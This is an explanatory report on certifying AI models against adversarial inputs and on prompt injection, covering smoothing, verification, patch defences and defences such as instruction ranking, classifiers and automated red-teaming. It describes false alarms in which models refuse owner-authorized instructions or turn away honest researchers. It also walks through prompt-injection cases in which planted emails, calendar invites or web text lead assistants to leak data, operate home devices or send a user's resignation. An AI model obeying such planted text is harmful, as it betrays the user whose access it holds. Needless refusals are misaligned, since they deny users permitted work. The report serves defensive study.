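Here *p_A* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and *p_B* is the share that get the runner-up. The function *Φ*⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5,

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

In the worst case, a shift of 0.3 would cut the winning share from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 would cut it to 50%. The formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the model, because for any shift beyond the formula's limit, Cohen and colleagues could construct a classifier that has the same shares but fails.

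A distance of 0.64 is small for a picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Spread evenly, a change of 0.64 alters each value by 0.64/388, or 0.42 of a grey level. A sticker that changes 1% of the values by half their range has a distance of 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19, which is 30 times the certified distance.

More copies would not close the gap. The program estimates *p_A* from a sample and uses a cautious lower figure, so even if all 100,000 copies in a test agreed, the certificate at *σ* = 0.5 would reach only about 1.9. Reaching 19 with the same number of copies would require noise with a standard deviation of about five times the whole range from black to full brightness, which would make the sign unrecognisable.

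Cohen and colleagues measured the method on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at the stated distance. The table also gives this distance in grey levels, as if the change were spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture.

| Certified distance | Grey levels per value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 67% | 49% |
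| 1.0 | 0.7 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 44% | 12% |

The guarantee covers every change within its distance, including changes made by an attacker who knows the model completely. It works for a network of any size and design because the proof uses only the votes. The chance that an unrepresentative sample led the program to a wrong result is at most 0.1%. The guarantee covers only the label's stability, so the label may still be wrong.

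Computing time is also a problem for road vehicles. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on one graphics card, during which a car at 60 km/h covers about 1.8 km. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. Faster chips shorten these times but don't reduce the number of copies needed. An attacker can also deliberately cause close votes so that the classifier abstains often, which leaves the system with no output instead of a wrong one.

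### Proofs that follow the network layer by layer

A formal verifier starts with the range each input value may take and uses the network's own arithmetic to calculate, layer by layer, the range each later value can reach. If the score for "stop sign" stays above every other score throughout these ranges, no permitted change can alter the label.

Simple ranges grow too wide, and the excess multiplies with more layers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *x₁* + *x₂* and *x₁* − *x₂*, which each lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds the two results. Adding their ranges gives −4 to 4, but the *x₂* terms cancel, so the sum is 2*x₁* and its true range is −2 to 2. If safety required the sum to stay above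 −3, the simple method would fail to prove this, even though it is true.

A better method, CROWN, keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so terms such as *x₂* can cancel. It must still approximate the units that replace negative numbers with zero. When the bounds are too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into two branches, one assuming that a unit's input is positive and the other that it is negative, and bounds each branch separately. Exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of units.

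Memory also limits the size of networks that can be certified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the stored parameters between two graphics cards, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. They obtained a complete proof for one of the larger competition networks, an image classifier with a few million parameters. Splitting the calculation itself cut memory by about half but made the bounds much looser in deep networks.

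An annual competition shows how large a network researchers try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 problems, each asking a tool to prove or refute one property of one network within a time limit. The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It appears in 18 problems, some of which allow a change to a single pixel. The vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of current AI systems, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their makers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the permitted change for them is one grey level. Tools can run out of time on these problems, so the networks they can routinely verify are smaller than those they attempt.

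This method is even harder to apply to total distance, the measure that smoothing uses. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call tight verification for this measure a significant open challenge. Their new bounds raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods on five networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures.

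Verification is more promising for networks with few inputs. One network in a verification competition, designed to avoid collisions between aircraft, has 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters. A verifier can check it over whole ranges of physical conditions. A proof for an image classifier covers only images close to one picture, so it doesn't extend to the new images a car constantly encounters. The competition also includes networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters that predict operating settings for a power grid. The verifier checks whether the predicted settings keep voltages, generators and power lines within their limits, or close enough to them, for every demand near a given level.

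The proof holds for the mathematical network, but the product runs an approximation of it. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the chip and the order of operations, so an input close to the decision boundary can get a different label on the device. The competition's earlier rules tolerated small violations, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026 but concede that borderline cases remain.

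A mistake in the verifier would also invalidate the proof. The competition discourages such mistakes by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and giving 10 for a correct one. Vibecheck, a tool built in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, came second out of 13, so the judges can't have found many of its answers wrong.

### Certificates for stickers

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence, assumes a limit on the area an attacker may change, not on the total distance. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Their attacker may place one square patch anywhere in the picture, with any content, covering at most 2.4% of the area. On their 128 by 128 pixel pictures, such a patch can change a picture by a total distance of about 35, far more than smoothing could certify.

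The defence covers part of the picture with a blank square and runs the classifier on the result, repeating this for 36 positions of the square. The positions overlap so that at least one square hides the patch entirely, wherever it is. If all 36 labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each square that gave a minority label and adds each of the other squares in turn. If a minority label stays the same with every added square, the defence returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

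To certify a picture, the developer checks in advance that the classifier gives the correct label with every single square and every pair of squares added, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker then adds a patch, the square that hides it still gives the correct label, alone or with any other square. So if all 36 single squares give the same label, that label is correct. If a different square gives a wrong label, adding the square that hides the patch restores the correct one, so the wrong label fails the test. If most squares give the wrong label, the correct label is in the minority, but it stays the same whichever second square is added, so it becomes the final answer.

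With ordinarily trained classifiers, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of pictures. The blank square often hid the digits on speed limit signs, and without them the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With the smaller of their two networks, they could certify none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test. They then trained the classifiers on pictures with pairs of blank squares, placed more often over the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for the larger.

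With the defence, the larger network classified 93.7% of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary classifier without it. Under actual patch attacks, the defended network scored 85.7% and the undefended classifier scored 80.7%. The attacks were digital and aimed at the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attacker would probably lower the defended network's score. No single patch within the limit could reduce that network's accuracy below 60% on the 2,000 test pictures.

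The guarantee would not cover two stickers, a larger sticker, or an infrared pattern projected across the whole sign. It also would not cover an attack on the software that locates the sign in the camera image before the classifier processes it. The size limit matters in practice because *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that one masking defence's certified accuracy fell sharply as patches grew. That defence is designed to detect an attack, not to recover the right label. In the same tests, which used real patches, certificates understated the measured protection more on road signs than on ImageNet, so an attacker cannot necessarily exploit a picture that lacks a certificate.

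### Why text is harder to certify

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but words are discrete. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason smoothing with Gaussian noise does not carry over to language models, and adds that the fixed text an application wraps around a user's message has to stay intact. The framework removes random parts of the text instead of adding noise. *AdaptDel* (2025) also smooths by deletion, at a rate that can vary.

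These methods need another measure of distance, and the obvious one, the number of characters or words changed, matches meaning badly. "Do not unlock the door" and "Do now unlock the door" differ by one letter but call for opposite actions. A polite paraphrase of the first sentence might share almost no words with it and still call for the same action. A certificate based on edits would therefore require the same answer in some cases where the answer ought to change, and would leave out rewordings that keep the meaning, which an attacker is free to use. The 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures that misled people show a milder version of this problem in images.

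Most of the recent work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce output its maker has forbidden. SmoothLLM, the first method with a formal certificate against them, makes *N* copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds as

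$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

where *α* is the chance that the jailbreak fails on one altered copy. With ten copies and *α* = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. With *α* = 0.4, it holds only 37% of the time, which is slightly worse than using a single copy.

The certificate depends on *α*, which it derives from the assumption that an attack always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on jailbreaks found by optimisation and jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and concluded that it rarely holds. Success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some threshold. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability, and estimates that probability from data. This is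 more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker than the one smoothing gives for images. The image guarantee covers any attack within the certified distance, while this one covers attacks that behave like those in the sample, so it may not cover a jailbreak written to survive spelling mistakes.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the analysis to smoothing defences in general. Its own method only needs to send prompts to a model, so it can protect commercial models whose parameters are secret. The paper reports that the method works against both established and adaptive attacks. As in SmoothLLM, the guarantee relies on a test, which someone has to supply, for whether a response counts as a jailbreak. Harmful answers that the test misses are not counted as failures.

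Hidden instructions in an email fit this framework even less well. A certificate depends on how far an input has moved from a harmless original, but an outsider who emails someone's AI assistant writes the whole message, so there is no original to measure from.

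## How hidden instructions hijack assistants and browsers

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. When a user asks an assistant to summarise their messages, the software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the messages into one input. If a message contains an instruction, the assistant may follow it, using the user's access to email, files and devices.

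Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input and train the model to favour instructions from its maker and owner. Both measures help most of the time, but neither is guaranteed to work, because the markers are themselves input and the model learned its preference from examples. The owner may see nothing wrong, because white text on a white page is invisible to a person but readable by software that extracts the characters.

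### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website takes a customer's name from a form and pastes it into a query. A customer who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it, and could then read or change everything the shop has stored. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the query with a blank where the name belongs, and the database works out which operations to perform. The website sends the name separately, and the database uses whatever the customer typed only to fill the blank.

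In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not separate instructions from data. A database processes commands and stored values differently, while a model only predicts the next fragment of text. Developers use filters, special training and markers to try to impose a distinction that the model itself does not make. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that they will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

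The NCSC article suggests comparing the assistant instead to a "confused deputy", a program with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges manages to use. A stranger cannot open the owner's mailbox, but the assistant can, and the stranger can write to the assistant. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by checking who is making the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable way to make that check.

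*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison with SQL also understates the possible damage. SQL injection mostly affects the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to use, and the instructions can arrive in an image or a sound recording as well as in text. David C worries about how quickly companies are adding language models to most applications. Websites came to depend on databases just as quickly, without protecting them, before SQL injection peaked around 2010.

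### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files the employee can open, then adding relevant ones to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use this search to steal company data by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

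The email read like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts let it through. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a sensitive subject, its search retrieved the outsider's email along with the internal files. Copilot followed the email's instructions and included an image in its answer, with confidential details written into the image's web address. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, and this request carried the details to the attacker.

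Two further safeguards should have prevented this. One removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The other allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses on request.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral also describe later changes that strip such links and embedded images from incoming outside content. These changes block the route for sending data out, but the model can still treat text in an email as an instruction.

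Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. That claim needs some care because only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In each attack, the assistant can read private data, take in text from strangers, and send data out.

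### Calendar invitations that opened the windows

Google's Gemini assistants can read a user's calendar and email, open apps on a phone, and control home devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents sent to their own accounts. They then asked Gemini everyday questions, such as what meetings were coming up. Gemini read the invitation to answer, which brought the planted instructions into the conversation.

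The team demonstrated 14 attack scenarios and published them in August 2025. In some of them, Gemini opened the windows in an apartment and switched on the boiler. It also deleted calendar events, streamed video of the user through Zoom, and revealed the user's location by opening a web page. Unlike many of the attacks on cameras, these needed neither special hardware nor knowledge of the model's parameters.

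The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. By late June, it had added more user confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected prompts. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all of them working against the real products.

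Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Their scale, adapted from a car-security standard, combines an attack's likelihood with the harm it would do. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as equipment, skill and preparation time. An attack scores 2.67, or "very likely", if a beginner could prepare it within a day on a laptop, knowing only the victim's email address, and a routine question would set it off at any time. None of the six scores reflects how often anyone has tried such an attack, so the 73% measures how easy and harmful the attacks are and is a poor guide to how many people will suffer them. The team estimated that suitable defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

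### A browser assistant that accepted forged clicks

An assistant inside a browser can act on any site its user is signed in to. Claude for Chrome, an extension made by Anthropic, offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security showed that the extension did not check whether a person had made the click (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

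Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the reading then happened silently. The attacker first had to get an extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than sending an email.

This attack exploited a mistake in the program code that starts the model's tasks, and it used no hidden text. The model received a genuine task from its own maker's software. Checking that a person made the click would close this route without any change to the model, much as parameterised queries closed off SQL injection. A maker can therefore fix the forged click completely, but can only reduce the chance that the model obeys a planted sentence.

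### How one injection can persist and spread

EchoLeak did its damage in a single answer, but Brodt and colleagues argue that newer attacks, which they call "promptware", behave more like malware. They describe a seven-stage "kill chain", the security term for the steps of an intrusion. Defenders have a chance to stop the attack at each stage.

| Stage | What happens, in general terms |
|---|---|
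| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's input |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its trained refusals |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked assistant finds out which data and tools it can reach |
| Persistence | The instruction enters the assistant's memory, or a store of documents that it searches |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the assistant new instructions |
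| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other apps on the device, or other people's assistants |
| Action on objective | The assistant sends out data, makes a payment or operates a device |

A hidden instruction in an email usually affects only the conversation in which the assistant reads that email. But if the assistant saves the instruction as one of the user's preferences, it becomes much harder to remove. It can then influence conversations on unrelated subjects weeks later, even if the user has deleted the email.

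An attack can spread within a device or between people. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated spread within a device with a calendar invitation that reached Zoom through Gemini. For spread between people, they cite Morris-II, an earlier research project in which a prompt acted as a worm, passing from one AI email assistant to another. Such a worm needs only assistants that can both read and send email.

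Brodt and colleagues examined 36 prominent studies and incidents involving production systems. In their abstract, they report at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they report at least 15. Either count shows that such attacks are possible in real products. But the collection mixes researchers' demonstrations with incidents, and prominent cases are probably more elaborate than typical ones, so the share of attacks with four or more stages doesn't predict what criminals will do.

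Conventional malware does the same thing each time it runs, but a model may follow a planted instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next, which helps defenders. If an attack has to complete five independent stages, and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Defences that halve the chance at every stage would lower that to 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Real stages are not independent, because a model that has accepted one planted instruction may be more likely to accept the next. Attackers can also skip stages, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge. If the planted text asks for something the assistant would do for its owner anyway, getting it into the input may be enough.

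### What people have planted on the web and in email

Site operators planted most of the instructions to AI systems that researchers have counted on the public web, and many are attempts to keep those systems away. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Site operators had planted about 80% of these injections. Searches of two catalogues of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

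The table shows what the instructions seemed intended to achieve. Some of them count under more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots posing as people | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
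| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Thirteen attempts to extract secrets is very few for a collection this large, partly because of the search method. Searching for a list of known phrases finds blunt commands but misses an email like EchoLeak's, which read as normal business. The choice of phrases also partly explains why 99% of the injections found openly tried to replace the model's task. Public web pages are also a poor place to look for attacks on particular people, which are more likely to arrive by email.

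Google scanned the same public web archive, Common Crawl, and likewise found mostly pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to deter AI agents. It found a few instructions to steal data or delete a user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site authors, and Google did not see significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the increase could be a handful of pages or a great many. The security company Forcepoint published its own findings from the live web in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

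Other evidence from 2026 points more clearly to people seeking money. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The security company Zscaler found websites whose hidden text was designed to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to a July report (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). By October, Barracuda, another security company, had found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). These findings show that people are attempting such attacks, which EchoLeak and the Gemini study could not show, but not how much anyone has stolen.

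The largest collection of these injections comes from an AI browser in everyday use. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of the AI search company Perplexity, started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that the browser's agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that automatic checks had flagged as suspicious. It had three AI models judge each page twice and kept those in which at least four of the six judgments found an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. That left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. After further checks, the published collection included 32,187 of these injections.

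Browser agents therefore encounter planted instructions in ordinary use. The types Chen and colleagues saw frequently included fake policy updates and fake verification requests. Because their collection starts from suspicious pages, it cannot show how often a typical user's agent encounters such instructions, and it leaves out anything the first checks missed.

Marketers have already tried to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memory. Over 60 days, researchers at Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. The companies put the prompts behind website buttons that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance,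 and at least one sold security products. Whether the instruction worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the earlier cases in its own Copilot.

### Can anyone solve it?

OpenAI predicted in December 2025 that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved. Google's Gavish (2026) likewise wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that engineers cannot solve the problem once and move on. Both companies sell assistants, so they have an interest in lowering expectations, but David C, who has no assistant to sell, reached much the same view. So did Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP, in a June 2026 talk described in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

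Their case is strong for current models, which do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, so no list of bad phrases can be complete. The case is weaker as a prediction about all future models, because nobody has proved that a model which reads ordinary language must lack such a boundary. David C's claim is explicitly about current models.

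Developers may not be able to keep successful attacks rare, and even rare successes can add up. Across seven models, injections collected by Chen and colleagues worked on 0.49% to 4% of tasks in their original form, but on 31% to 95% after an automated attacker revised them. An injection that works once in 200 readings would still work 5,000 times if assistants read it a million times.

Microsoft (2025) takes the more promising approach. It assumes that some injections will get past every filter, and designs its products so that those injections should not affect customers' security. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Microsoft also uses ordinary software rules to block known ways of sending data out. These rules work every time, whatever the model does, provided they cover the route the attacker takes. EchoLeak got past two such rules because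 each had a gap, but these gaps are conventional software flaws that a programmer can find and close.

Attacks are much harder to make harmless when the attacker only wants to change what the assistant tells its owner. People give an assistant a web page so that the page will influence the answer, and no permission setting can separate fair influence from dishonest influence. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 5, revised attacks that sought only a different answer succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 8% for those that required a change in an application. A maker can require confirmation before the assistant unlocks a door, but it has no equivalent safeguard against a biased recommendation of a doctor or an investment, which the owner may act on without suspecting the source.

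## Training models and filters to resist hidden instructions

Developers who cannot stop strangers from sending instructions to an assistant can still make it less likely to obey them. Some defences train the model to resist hidden instructions, while others label or screen incoming text or check the model's actions before it takes them. Each can lower the attack success rate but can also interfere with legitimate tasks.

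### An order of authority among instructions

Instruction hierarchy training teaches the model to rank instructions by who gave them. The maker's rules come first, then the app developer's instructions, then the user's. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a search result, has no authority of its own.

Developers teach the model this ranking by example, and OpenAI researchers published a version of the method in 2024. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products. The chatbot should answer in French if a customer asks, because that doesn't conflict with the shop's rule, but it should politely refuse if a customer tells it to forget the rule. If a product review contains an instruction to send the customer's address somewhere, the chatbot should ignore the instruction and answer the customer's question. Developers train the model on many such cases and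 reward it for the right response.

Once a model has learned the ranking, using it takes almost no extra computation, because no separate program has to run. False alarms occur when the model distrusts instructions that the owner wants carried out. For example, someone who tells an assistant to follow the instructions in a letter from the school has authorized those instructions, but a model that has learned to distrust letters too much will refuse or keep asking for permission.

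OpenAI reports separate results for direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect ones, which arrive through a tool. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. It failed against about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and 287 in 10,000 indirect ones. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because emails and web pages are full of requests, and the model has to identify the ones its owner would want it to act on.

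### Marking untrusted text

The ranking only helps if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. Markers in the input label each part, for example as the user's message or the result of a web search. Chat software typically reserves special symbols for these markers and neutralizes any copies in incoming text, so an outsider can't create a false boundary by typing the symbols. Microsoft has developed additional methods that it calls spotlighting. One of them puts a special character between all the words of an untrusted document to mark the text throughout as coming from someone else.

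Markers make the input slightly longer, and heavier marking can make a document harder for the model to read. Markers don't flag attacks, but they can make the model too reluctant to follow useful instructions in a marked document, such as the steps in a manual.

Marking fails when the software doesn't know where text came from, as when a user pastes an email into the chat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company published. It adds an exception, which *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (Digital Matters, 2026) traces to text that users paste into their own prompts. Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in such text, which Anthropic calls a regression from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Digital Matters looked for a figure showing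 the size of the regression and found none.

The exception matters because people often paste text into prompts. An employee who pastes in a job application and asks for a summary puts the applicant's words in the part of the input meant for the user's own. Only the wording then distinguishes the request from the application. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, includes the handling of pasted text among the behaviours they can address through prompts and the surrounding software. A chat app can usually detect that its user has pasted something, so it could label that text for the model.

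### Training against an automated attacker

Examples written by people soon run out, and a model that has learned to resist them may still fall for something new. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a way to keep producing new ones for the agent in its Atlas browser:

1. A language model trained as an attacker writes a candidate injection, for example in an email.
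2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it reads that email, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, makes the attacker better at getting the agent to do harm.
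5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that still work, so that it learns to ignore them and stay with the user's task.
6. OpenAI releases the new agent, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's input.

In one attack found this way, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers.

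By July 2026, OpenAI had extended the idea by training an attacker and defenders together, as *GPT-Red* (2026) describes. The attacker, GPT-Red, earns a reward for each valid failure it causes. The defenders earn rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

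In a copy of a public red teaming contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Anthropic had written in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's result suggests this is no longer a safe assumption. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

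OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Because a model that does less is harder to attack, OpenAI also had to check for false alarms. It reports that ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI kept the test scenarios out of training, but used the same attacker that had supplied the training examples. Like a hardened image classifier, the model may mainly resist the kind of attack it trained on, so a fair test needs attacks from a different attacker.

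### Safeguard classifiers, and attackers who are also users

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes both kinds. Before the model acts on a web page or email, a "probe" inspects the text and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. When the model then tries to use a tool, for example to send a message, another classifier can block the call if it looks dangerous. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode, though the probes also run without it in many products.

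Each check takes computing time, and an agent may read hundreds of pages in one task. False alarms are a bigger problem because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight web pages per million. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of those pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million pages, it would flag about 8 with real injections and 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. Even if Khodayari and colleagues missed nine in ten injections, more than 90% of the flags would be wrong.

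The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. If the software stopped the task at every flag, owners would soon switch the protection off. In its browser extension, Anthropic has used flags to adjust the model's behavior, which disrupts the owner's work less when a flag is wrong. A developer can also raise the threshold for flagging, but then more attacks get through. A threshold low enough to catch the EchoLeak email might have flagged a lot of ordinary office mail.

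In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants forbidden output such as instructions for a weapon. Ranking instructions by authority doesn't fully solve this problem, because the model is supposed to help the user. Makers use the same kind of classifier against jailbreaks because it works separately from the conversation. It can assess a request or an answer by its content, however the user arrived at it, and its maker can retrain it without retraining the main model. False alarms affect people with legitimate reasons to ask. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives, so some honest security researchers are probably being turned away. Some of the classifiers on Opus 5 passed flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, which can still give the user an answer. Resistance to jailbreaks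 can also decline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models in November after such a decline.

### Published success rates

Anthropic breaks down its prompt injection results by surface (the kind of environment the agent works in), number of attempts and safeguards. Each percentage in the table is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. The safeguards are auto mode in the newer browser test and probes alone in the coding and computer-use tests. In computer use, the model operates ordinary programs through the screen. The results are for models that reason at length before they act, except for the Opus 4.5 figure, which comes from an older browser test.

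| Model | Surface | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser (older test) | 100 | – | About 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | Browser | 10 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | Browser | 10 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
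| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |

Training made a large difference in resistance to hidden instructions between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released two months apart. In the browser, though, safeguards provided most of the protection. Without them, Mythos 5 was about 30 times as easy to hijack as Sonnet 5, but neither was hijacked with auto mode on.

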